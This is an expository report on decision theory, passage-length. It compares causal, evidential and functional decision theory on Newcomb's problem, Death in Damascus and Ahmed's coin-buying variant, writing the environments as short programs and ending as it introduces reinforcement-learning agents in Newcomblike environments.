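# Problems every agent loses and problems that punish one named procedure

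## Decision problems, predictors and decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Philosophers and mathematicians test its principles on decision problems, which are short invented situations with fixed options and known payoffs. Many of these problems include a predictor, which works out what the agent will choose before the agent acts. In these problems, a choice can go badly because the predictor foresaw it.

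Suppose there are two doors, with $1,000 behind one and nothing behind the other. In one version, a perfect predictor works out which door you will open and puts the money behind the other one. Anyone in your place would get nothing, whichever door they opened. In another version, the predictor works out which door a particular computer program, X, would open in this situation, instead of you, and puts the money behind the other one. X gets nothing, and so does anyone else who opens the same door as X, but anyone who opens the other door gets $1,000.

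The predictor that foils everyone creates a problem every agent loses. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) discuss at length in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The predictor that consults X creates a problem aimed at a named procedure. Both results are called losses, but each may come from a fault in the agent or only from the way the problem was built. Deciding which requires a few definitions and one much-argued example.

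### Environments, procedures and expected value

The environment is everything in a decision problem except the agent. It turns facts about the agent into an outcome. In the two-door stories, the only relevant fact is which door the agent opens, but an environment could also pay tall people more.

A decision procedure is a fully specified method that takes a description of a decision problem and returns a choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat defining such a process precisely as the way to say what a good decision is. A decision theory is the less specific principle behind a family of procedures. For example, two programs could both follow the principle "Do whatever has the best expected result" but break ties differently and so open different doors. X has to be a procedure because a principle alone does not determine which door the predictor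 should leave empty.

A predictor can work by ordinary means. It might run a copy of the agent's program in advance, or it might know the agent well enough to be right 99 times in 100.

The main decision theories all rank acts by expected value, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, the expected value of an act *a* is the sum, over the possible states *s* of the world, of P(*s*, supposing *a*) × u(*a*, *s*), where u(*a*, *s*) is how good it is to do *a* when the world is in state *s*. The theories disagree about what "supposing *a*" means.

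An example in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why a decision theory must let the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act. A student reasons that, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, studying would only mean less fun, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Schwarz gives passing a value of 1 without fun and 5 with fun, and failing a value of −8 without fun and −2 with fun. Studying then has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study. But studying is both a cause of passing and evidence that she will pass, so the example does not settle which of those connections should determine the probabilities.

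### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem separates the two connections. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would one-box. You know all of this, but not what it predicted.

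| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the principle that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The predictor filled the boxes before you chose, so your choice cannot cause the million to be there. If *p* is your probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. Schwarz supports this with an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you richer. She signals "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice without looking at her and seem to have no reason to ignore it.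 However, the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so a CDT agent usually finds the opaque box empty and gets only $1,000.

In the formula, CDT uses P(*s* | do(*a*)). The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation and means setting the act to *a* in a causal model and recalculating only what is causally downstream of the act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the principle that you should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes the expected outcome best. It uses the ordinary conditional probability P(*s* | *a*), the probability of *s* given that you do *a*. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy. If you learn that you one-box, you should be 99% confident that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. If you learn that you two-box, the chance of the million falls to 1%, so two-boxing is worth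 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box and usually leaves with the million. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Causal theorists object that an act can be good news without causing a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts with efficacious ones. Levinstein and Soares, who are not defending CDT, give a clear example. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, has written a letter asking you for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house is clean and you will pay, or the house has termites and you will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house is clean, so an EDT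 agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, so a CDT agent keeps the money.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including, at least approximately, inside the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working on the same sum. No signal passes between them, yet it would be odd to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stayed the same. An FDT agent therefore reasons that if its procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model very probably did too. Its expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so it takes one box.

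That agreement with EDT is partly due to the choice of example. Faced with the termite letter, an FDT agent refuses to pay, because its policy affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. FDT's formula keeps CDT's "do" operator but applies it to the output of the decision procedure instead of the physical act.

Two older theories appear in the early examples. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky developed first, also treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation, but it updates on the agent's observations before calculating. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates whole policies without that update. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, FDT began as an attempt to write up the motivation behind both and can be considered TDT's successor. However, Dai meant UDT to be closer to EDT and declined to co-author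 the FDT paper.

None of this has settled whether to take one box or both. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds no consensus between EDT and CDT after decades of debate. One-boxers end up richer, but causal theorists often reply that the problem rewards irrationality, which amounts to calling it unfair. For this report, it matters more that different theories can make different choices in the same fixed environment, and that the payoffs depend on how a predictor forecast those choices.

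### The environment as a program

A story about a predictor leaves a good deal vague. How does she do it, and what exactly does she respond to? One way to remove the vagueness is to write the whole situation as a computer program. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, did this for Newcomb's problem. With the variables renamed, the program looks like this:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
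    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

U is the universe and A is the agent's program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. U runs A twice. The first run is the predictor's simulation, and its result decides what goes into the opaque box. The second run is the actual choice. Since A is the same program in both runs and has no input that could differ between them, it returns the same number each time. If that number is 1, U returns 1,000,000, and if it is 2, U returns 1,000. The other two payoffs in the table, $0 and $1,001,000, never occur because this predictor is never wrong.

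Removing the definition of A leaves a decision problem, which is an environment with a slot for an agent's program. Any agent can go into the slot, so we can compare how different agents do in the same environment. Similarly, a decision procedure has a slot for the description of an environment.

The theories differ in how they evaluate two-boxing in this program. A CDT agent changes `choice` to 2 and leaves `prediction` as it was. An FDT agent changes the value of A(), which changes both `choice` and `prediction`. An EDT agent treats `choice` as evidence and infers `prediction` from it.

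FDT in particular faces a difficulty here, because A() returns one definite number. If it returns 1, then to suppose that it returned 2 is to suppose a mathematical falsehood, like supposing that a correct sum had a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein held that no satisfactory theory of such suppositions yet existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this lack is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They argue that people manage this sort of reasoning well enough in practice, but that does not supply the missing theory.

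U can find out what A does by running it, but A cannot find out what U does by running U, because the first line of U would run A, which would run U again, and no call would ever finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that attempts to model both the players of a game and their environment as Turing machines (idealised computers) fail for standard reasons of this self-referential kind. For example, if two players each work out the other's move by simulation, and one copies the move it finds while the other plays the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent with both strategies.

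So the agent has to reason about the environment without running it. It can treat U's source code and its own as text and look for proofs about what the code does. In the example that opens *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015), the agent's program mentions U only inside quoted sentences, such as the claim that U returns 10 if A takes a certain action, and checks whether those sentences are provable in ordinary arithmetic. Because the agent never runs U, the regress doesn't start.

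Slepnev's agent for Newcomb's problem works on the same plan, in three steps:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, look for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() returns this act, then U() returns that amount".
3. Return the act with the highest proven amount.

Steps 2 and 3 are straightforward. The text of U alone is enough to prove that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. Step 1 guards against misleading proofs, though it looks perverse. In logic, "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 42" is true whenever A() does not return 1. An agent that found a proof of that sentence might two-box because of it, which would make the sentence true.

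Step 1 prevents this. Suppose the system proved the sentence about 42. It also proves the sentence about 1,000,000, and together they imply that A() does not return 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return some act that the system had proved it would not take, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore proves no conflicting amounts, and the agent one-boxes and gets the million. Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops, so that the agent can tell when no proof exists. No real computer could do that for every program, so the result concerns an idealised agent.

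The two-door stories fit the same mould. This is the environment that foils everyone:

```
def U():
    empty = A()
    return 0 if A() == empty else 1000
```

For the environment aimed at X, change one letter:

```
def U():
    empty = X()
    return 0 if A() == empty else 1000
```

Here X() is the door that X opens when its task is this environment. In the upper version, the two calls to A agree whatever program fills the slot, so U returns 0. In the lower version, U returns 0 for X and for every program that opens the same door as X, and 1,000 for every other program. Like any other agent, X can only reason about the text of U, so if X always reaches a decision, the call to X finishes and the environment is well defined.

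## Death in Damascus and losses no agent can avoid

The two-door environment in which every agent loses is a simplified version of an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man protests that he expected Death to look for him in Damascus. Death replies that their appointment was always in Aleppo, which is why seeing him in Damascus was a surprise.

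Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned the old story into a decision problem. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, mentions a 1933 version by Somerset Maugham and others, set in different cities, dating from the ninth century or earlier. Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book, which lists a time and a city for each person. A person dies if and only if he is in the listed city at the listed time. Death fills in the book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man knows this, so being in either city is strong evidence that his appointment is there.

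### The payoffs

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with exact numbers, in which the world is deterministic and Death's predictions are perfect. Survival is worth $1,000,000. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, on the reasoning that most people would prefer to spend their last night with loved ones than on a camel. If dying in Damascus counts as $0, the payoffs are:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
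|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Two of these four payoffs can never occur, as the problem shows when written as a program:

```
def U():
    death = A()
    agent = A()
    payoff = 0 if agent == death else 1000000
    if agent == "Aleppo":
        payoff = payoff - 1000
    return payoff
```

The two calls to A, one for the entry in Death's book and one for the actual choice, return the same city, so the agent never gets the million. That leaves one outcome for each choice, and a table of these is the problem's outcome map:

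| Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 |
| Flee to Aleppo | −$1,000 |

Both choices end in death. A better procedure would not save the agent, because the only thing about A that affects the result is the city it returns. (A coin that Death could not predict would change matters, but a deterministic world contains no such coin.)

A problem every agent loses is an environment in which no agent gets a good outcome, whatever its procedure. In symbols, if G is the set of good outcomes, then the outcome U(A) lies outside G for every procedure A. The environment must stay the same as A varies. Death's rule meets this condition because Death goes wherever the agent goes, whoever the agent is.

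The definition also depends on what counts as good. If only survival counts, every agent loses, but if dying without wasting $1,000 is good enough, any agent who stays in Damascus wins. So saying only that an agent lost is not very informative.

### The part of the loss that depends on the choice

Compare each result with staying in Damascus and surviving, which would be worth $1,000,000. Call that hoped-for outcome *v*, the best entry in the outcome map *m*, and the entry for a particular act *o*(*a*). The agent's shortfall is then the sum of two parts:

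*v* − *o*(*a*) = (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − *o*(*a*))

The shortfall is $1,001,000 for an agent that flees ($1,000,000 plus $1,000) and $1,000,000 for an agent that stays.

The part *v* − *m* does not depend on the act, so it is the same for every agent. No agent could have had that million, so its loss is no evidence against any decision procedure. The other part is $1,000 for an agent that flees and zero for one that stays. Only this part, which is a thousand times smaller, can differ between agents.

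In Gibbard and Harper's original problem, the agent has no incentive to avoid the journey, so both entries in the outcome map are the same and no theory can do better than another. Armendt cites a 1984 paper by Reed Richter for a version with a small incentive against travel. That incentive makes the problem a test of decision theories, because an agent can now do better by not travelling.

### Which agents flee

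An EDT agent stays in Damascus. If it stays, it should expect to meet Death there and get $0, and if it flees, it should expect to meet Death in Aleppo and lose $1,000. The agent also stays if Death is fallible but has the same probability *r* of being right about either choice. Staying then has an evidential value of (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth $1,000 less.

An FDT agent stays in Damascus too. Death's prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, so if the agent decides to flee, Death will be waiting in Aleppo. Fleeing would cost $1,000 and gain nothing.

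A CDT agent has more trouble. The book is already written and the agent's journey cannot alter it, so the agent holds Death's location fixed when comparing the two cities. Let *q* be its probability that Death will be in Damascus. The causal values are then:

- staying: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000
- fleeing: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The agent also knows that Death predicts perfectly, so *q* must equal the agent's probability of staying. If the agent is certain that it will stay, *q* is 1, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth $999,000, so it should flee. But if it is certain that it will flee, *q* is 0, staying is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so it should stay.

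A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. Neither city is ratifiable for a CDT agent because, as Gibbard and Harper put it, "thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

Yudkowsky and Soares see four ways for the agent to escape this loop. It could keep believing that it has chosen Damascus even while riding to Aleppo. It could keep revising its beliefs until Death arrives. It could stop after some number of revisions and act on its last calculation. Or it could become uncertain about its own choice by relying on a pseudorandom process that Death can predict but it cannot. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have developed versions of this last approach.

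### Joyce's equilibrium

*Cheating Death in Damascus* goes through Joyce's method with smaller sums, which this report multiplies by 1,000 to match the payoffs above. Suppose the agent begins 90% confident that it will stay. It calculates that staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. An agent that considers itself rational should take this result as evidence that it will flee, and so become more confident both that it will flee and that Death will be in Aleppo. It should adjust its probabilities gradually rather than jump straight to certainty, recalculating after each adjustment until the calculation gives it no reason to change them.

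That happens when the two causal values are equal:

(1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 = *q* × 1,000,000 − 1,000

2,000,000 × *q* = 1,001,000

*q* = 0.5005

So the agent ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay and 49.95% confident that it will flee. Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, which exactly offsets the $1,000 saved by staying there. The agent now calculates that each city is worth $499,500, even though it knows that it will die in whichever one it chooses.

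Whether deliberation reaches this point depends on how the agent adjusts its beliefs. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment towards the better-looking option is guaranteed to reach it in this problem. Adjustment in separate steps may swing back and forth, but it also settles if the later steps are suitably damped.

Causal theorists disagree about what the agent should do when the two cities have equal value. Joyce holds that the agent may choose either city or decide by tossing a coin of any bias. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what the agent should believe, but Armendt reads him as recommending that the agent randomise in the equilibrium proportions.

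Levinstein and Soares assume that the agent tosses a pseudorandom coin whose bias matches its beliefs. They argue that an agent that regularly faces such problems and expects to stay about half the time should, if its beliefs are accurate, stay about half the time. On this assumption, the expected waste is 0.4995 × $1,000 = $499.50. Without it, the expected waste could be anything from nothing to $1,000. A CDT agent that breaks the tie by staying does as well as the others. The complaint against CDT is therefore that it gives the agent no reason to prefer staying, even though staying saves $1,000.

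The waste is small here because the journey is cheap. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) gives a general form of the payoffs, in which fleeing can cost any amount up to the value of survival. If survival is worth *v* and fleeing costs *c*, the calculation above gives a probability of fleeing of 1/2 − *c*/(2*v*). The expected waste is this probability times *c*. With *v* still at $1,000,000, the expected waste is greatest when *c* is $500,000. The agent then flees a quarter of the time and wastes $125,000 on average. If fleeing cost more than survival was worth, a CDT agent would stay, because even escaping Death would not repay the cost.

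### Whether instability is itself a fault

Armendt argues that a decision theory is not at fault for recommending one city, then the other, then the first again. A good adviser doesn't waver without reason but does change the advice when relevant news comes in, and in this problem the news comes from the agent's own deliberation. Each recommendation is correct given the agent's beliefs at that moment, and the agent should act on the beliefs it has when it must choose. If deliberation has ended in a tie, Armendt's advice is to "just pick".

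This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't address the $1,000 loss. An agent who "just picks" treats the two cities as equally good, even though one is certain to leave the agent $1,000 worse off than the other.

The causal theorist can also explain why either choice will look like a mistake afterwards. Suppose the agent flees and finds Death in Aleppo. The book already listed Aleppo, so if the agent had stayed in Damascus, with everything outside its control unchanged, it would have lived. If the agent instead stays and meets Death in Damascus, then it would have lived by going to Aleppo. Armendt accepts that an agent can foresee this regret. Because the regret would follow either choice, it does not show that either one is irrational.

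Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the regret depends on imagining that a perfect predictor was wrong. If the agent had been going to choose differently, the book would have had a different entry. Levinstein and Soares call it "cold comfort" to think that one would have lived in the other city, because the agent knew all along that it would die wherever it went. The CDT agent gives weight to the two payoffs in the table that can never occur. It compares its options as if it could still get the million, so a nonexistent chance of survival can outweigh the certain saving of $1,000.

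A causal theorist can answer that riding a camel to Aleppo does not change what Death wrote weeks ago. Objecting that CDT agents imagine something impossible is not enough, because FDT agents do too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that the difference between the theories is practical. In Damascus, the difference is whether the agent has a reason to save its $1,000.

In the 2021 blog post *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz raises another difficulty within CDT by questioning whether the undecided state is stable. Joyce's equilibrium looks stable if being undecided is worth the average of the two cities' causal values, which is $499,500. But if Death can also foresee how the indecision will end, an undecided agent is certain to die, and the expected payoff of its indecision is only −$499.50. Choosing either city outright still has a causal value of $499,500, so both now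 look better than remaining undecided. No choice is then ratifiable, and no state of indecision is stable. Khan, by contrast, treats a random choice in the right proportions as the one ratifiable act. They disagree about how to value such a choice when Death can predict its result.

In a comment on the post, Dmitri Gallow objects to treating indecision as an option. A standard theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the two cities are the only options, but if indecision is also an option, the theory both requires and forbids it. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option but maintains that a theory that recommends it must account for any penalty for being undecided.

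More broadly, Schwarz thinks a decision theory should provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and that these should not "fall silent" whenever no option is ratifiable. Schwarz is not sure whether the theory should then count every act as irrational, give no verdict, treat the matter as indeterminate, or use some further rule. A rule that chose the best entry in the outcome map would make the agent stay, but it would also take account of the link between choice and prediction that CDT excludes.

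Schwarz has another example in which insisting on a stable choice does much more harm. You can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet you there for a mildly unpleasant experience worth −1. Going to the other of those two cities avoids it and is worth 0. If he predicted Homs, he will fill Aleppo and Damascus with poison gas, and going to either is worth −25. You will be tortured in Homs whatever he predicted, and going there when he predicted it is worth −20.

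When his predictions are right, the outcomes are therefore −1 in Aleppo, −1 in Damascus and −20 in Homs. For a CDT agent, only going to Homs is ratifiable. Anyone confident of going to Aleppo would prefer Damascus, and anyone confident of going to Damascus would prefer Aleppo, but anyone confident of going to Homs expects gas in the other cities and is glad to avoid them. Schwarz is tempted to say that you would be crazy to go to Homs, but admits that a two-boxer could defend it. If the outcome map is the standard, the stable choice is 19 units worse than either unstable one, so instability is a poor guide to what an agent will lose.

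One can fairly ask why the outcome map should be the standard. Sjölander criticises Levinstein and Soares for asserting, without formal motivation, that EDT gets cases like Death in Damascus right and CDT gets them wrong, though Sjölander does not analyse that case. The criticism is only partly fair. Levinstein and Soares do give a reason, which is that there is no point in paying to flee if you are sure to die anyway. But they do not define what it means for a theory to perform well.

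Sjölander proposes defining a theory's performance as the average payoff across a population if a policy-maker made everyone follow the theory. The paper applies this definition to Newcomb's problem and to a case in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander finds that the ranking of the theories depends on how far the predictions respond to the policy. In Death in Damascus, the definition gives EDT $0 and CDT −$499.50 if Death still predicts perfectly under the new policy and CDT agents toss the matching coin. If Death's predictions did not respond to the policy at all, some people might go to a city that Death had not predicted and survive, and this would no longer be a problem every agent loses.

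## What a random choice changes

Death catches every agent only because nothing in the agent's world is random. If the agent could choose its destination by tossing a coin whose result nobody could foresee, it might go somewhere other than the place written in Death's book and live.

### Coins that a predictor can and cannot foresee

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, called the seed. The results show no obvious pattern. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls a coin pseudorandom if Death knows how it will land but the agent can detect no pattern in it beyond its bias. Such a coin is useless against Death. If A uses one, both calls to A do the same calculation from the same seed, so they still return the same city.

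No one can calculate the result of a truly random coin toss in advance. Each call to A makes its own toss, so the two results can differ. The predictor may know that the agent will toss the coin and what the coin's bias is, but not how the coin will land.

The difference between a pseudorandom coin and a truly random one depends on what the predictor knows. If the seed came from a clock the predictor could not read, the pseudorandom coin would protect the agent just as well.

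### The box game

A predictor simulates you and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation did not take. You then take one box. This is the two-door environment with a smaller prize, and a predictable agent gets nothing.

Suppose you have a truly random device and take the left box with probability *p*. The simulation uses its own random device with the same *p*. You win if you and the simulation take different boxes, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, you win 18% of the time and expect $18. The best value of *p* is 0.5, which gives you an even chance of winning and an expected $50.

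A more careful predictor could work out *p* and put the money in the box you are less likely to take. If *p* is 0.9, you win only 10% of the time. But a fair coin still gives you an expected $50, because you are equally likely to take either box.

The same reasoning works for any number of boxes. Suppose there are *n*, with the prize in the one you are least likely to take. Your probabilities of taking the various boxes add up to 1, so the smallest of them cannot exceed 1/*n*. That smallest probability is your chance of winning. You can reach 1/*n* by making every box equally likely, and nobody can do better. (If the predictor studied one named agent instead of you, you could.)

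In the two-box game, the best entry in the outcome map was $0 when the only choices were "left" and "right". Adding random choices raises the best entry to an expected $50. Every agent still falls at least $50 short of the hoped-for $100, and no procedure is to blame for that. A predictable agent falls short by another $50, and if it had a coin available, its own procedure is to blame for that additional loss.

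Many ordinary contests work this way. Suppose a building has three exits and the guards can cover only two. If they know a fugitive's habits, they will leave open the exit the fugitive is least likely to use, so the fugitive has at most a one-in-three chance of escaping. The odds are better when you choose a safe combination, because the thief has to guess the exact one you chose. If there are 10,000 combinations and the thief gets one guess, a random choice keeps the safe shut 99.99% of the time, however well the thief knows you.

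People are not very good at choosing randomly without a device. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people by predicting their next move from their past ones. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

Every agent loses the box game again if the predictor leaves both boxes empty when it foresees that you will choose at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if the result of the toss is not. A predictable agent then opens an empty box while the money is in the other one, and an agent who tosses a coin faces two empty boxes. Nozick included a similar rule in Newcomb's problem, which leaves the opaque box empty if the predictor expects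 you to decide by a coin toss.

### A random coin for a dollar

Suppose a merchant in Damascus offers the doomed man a truly random coin for $1. The man will stay if it lands heads and flee if it lands tails. Death can foresee whether he buys the coin but not how it will land.

The coin gives him a 50% chance of surviving wherever Death is waiting. Half the time he pays $1,000 to flee. If we again count dying in Damascus as $0, tossing the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, or $499,499 after he pays $1 for the coin. Without it, he can do no better than $0, so EDT and FDT agents buy the coin.

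A CDT agent does not. At Joyce's equilibrium, it already values each city at $499,500, and the coin offers the same value for an extra dollar. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the figure as $500,500 because they count staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of counting fleeing as a loss of $1,000. This adds the same amount to every option.)

A CDT agent would refuse to pay any price for the coin, whether or not it reaches that equilibrium. It values tossing the coin at the average of the values of staying and fleeing. An average can't exceed both numbers, so one city or the other always looks at least as good as a free coin and better than one that costs a dollar. If the coin were free, CDT would permit the agent to use it at equilibrium but would not require it to.

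Yudkowsky and Soares call this refusal "wildly irrational". They contrast it with failing to see that resistance is futile, which costs the agent only the price of the journey.

The coin greatly increases the part of the loss that depends on the choice. With the merchant present, the best entry in the outcome map rises from $0 to $499,499. A CDT agent that tosses the matching pseudorandom coin still averages −$499.50, which is $499,998.50 below the best entry. Breaking the tie by staying no longer avoids this loss, because staying is now $499,499 worse than buying the coin.

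This loss, unlike death itself, is evidence against CDT, because other agents in the same environment escape half the time and the CDT agent could have the same chance by paying a dollar.

### Dicing with Death

The coin offer comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", which presents it as a counterexample to CDT. In Ahmed's version the journey is free, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the coin costs a small fee. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the argument in three premises:

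1. CDT does not recommend buying the coin.
2. Buying the coin is the only rational choice.
3. A decision theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice here cannot be correct.

Lu accepts the first premise, which follows from the averaging argument, and disputes the other two.

Lu's simplest reply is that the agent doesn't need to pay the merchant for the coin. The philosopher William Harper suggested that a CDT agent whose reasoning leaves it evenly divided between the two cities has in effect become a chance device. If Death cannot foresee how the agent will break the tie, the agent already has an even chance of survival without the coin.

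The strength of this reply depends on which random processes Death can foresee. Schwarz's 2017 blog post *Dicing with death* works through the four combinations, with these average payoffs:

| Death foresees the coin | Death foresees the tie-break | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better whenever the tie-break is unpredictable. (The EDT agent gets 0 when Death foresees only the coin, assuming Death can also foresee which city the agent settles on.) Ahmed's objection applies only when Death foresees the tie-break but not the coin.

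Lu doubts that this combination makes sense. Death might extrapolate from the agent's past behaviour, but the agent has never been in this situation. Or Death might simulate the agent's reasoning, but this would only tell him that the agent ends up evenly divided. At that point even the agent cannot tell which city it will pick, so Lu asks how Death could.

An agent can't foresee the result of a pseudorandom tie-break, but a simulation that includes the tie-breaking routine and its seed will reproduce it. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a deterministic computer program whose source code the predictor knows. Lu's doubt is reasonable for an agent with real randomness, but not for a program like that.

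Ahmed's objection also holds when Death predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000, the journey is free and the coin costs $1. Then buying the coin is better than breaking the tie yourself if Death can guess your tie-break more than 50.0001% of the time.

Lu also argues that even if the case is coherent, our intuition about it comes from confusing two situations. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. You should use it, because the goalkeeper can then no longer predict your kick from what he sees. In the second, a goalkeeper with the same record picks a side as you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him would scar your hand without helping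 you score, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper because he made his prediction long ago.

But the second goalkeeper also saves 99% of ordinary penalties, and he would save only half of the randomised ones. If his record holds for kickers like you, those who accept the scar score about 50 times as often as those who don't. Lu is right that the gadget cannot move the goalkeeper, but causal theorists and their opponents already disagree about whether that settles the matter. The example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who would have bought the coin.

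The causal argument is also weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where the friend who could see into the opaque box gave the same advice whatever she saw. A friend who had read Death's book would name the city where Death was not going, and would never tell you to toss a coin, but you can't work out which city she would name. Lu acknowledges that the dominance argument for two-boxing has no counterpart here.

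Schwarz defends CDT differently, by denying that any option is rational in the troublesome case. Indecision is no more stable here than it was without the coin, and tossing the coin is unstable too. If you are confident that you will toss it, going straight to Aleppo looks better, because it gives you the same chance of survival without the fee. Schwarz illustrates this with a version in which tossing the coin means losing both arms. EDT still recommends tossing it, but if you were sure that you were about to do so, you would have an even chance of survival by going to Aleppo instead, and you would keep your arms.

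But an agent moved by this thought does not toss the coin, and Death will have foreseen that too. The even chance in Aleppo exists only for someone who was going to toss the coin but then did not, without Death foreseeing the change. Schwarz accepts that going directly to either city would be even worse than tossing. He also allows that some unstable choices are better than others, and that tossing the coin is the best of them by the most natural measure.

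In a last reply, Lu accepts that CDT agents do badly but blames the situation. One could equally invent a demon that punishes anyone who deliberates as a causal decision theorist, and this would hardly refute CDT. But the comparison is not close, because Death responds only to what the agent is going to do, not to the agent's theory. A causal theorist who bought the coin would have the same even chance as anyone else.

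### A game that the agent could refuse

Oesterheld and Conitzer turned the box game into a sale in which a CDT agent loses money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate. At first, the buyer has no coin whose flips the seller cannot predict.

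Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the $3 only 25% of the time. Buying is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, so an EDT agent declines. This is not a problem every agent loses, since any agent can decline to buy.

A CDT agent buys a box. It knows that at least one box contains money, because the seller cannot have predicted that it would take both. So it must assign at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, and it expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box.

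If the agent chooses a box by flipping a fair coin that the seller can't predict, the box is full at least half the time, so the agent gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives the agent a positive reason to use the coin. The agent is at most indifferent between the coin and the boxes, and if it breaks ties alphabetically, it keeps losing money.

The seller can also respond to a coin toss. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a random choice, a CDT buyer may suspect that they are empty and refuse to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore describe a seller who watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees a toss. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT agent chooses a box predictably and loses money as before.

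### Agents that learn by trial and error

The agents so far have known the rules of their environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose rewards also depend on their policy, meaning their probabilities of choosing each action. These agents estimate the value of each action and increasingly favour the one with the highest estimate.

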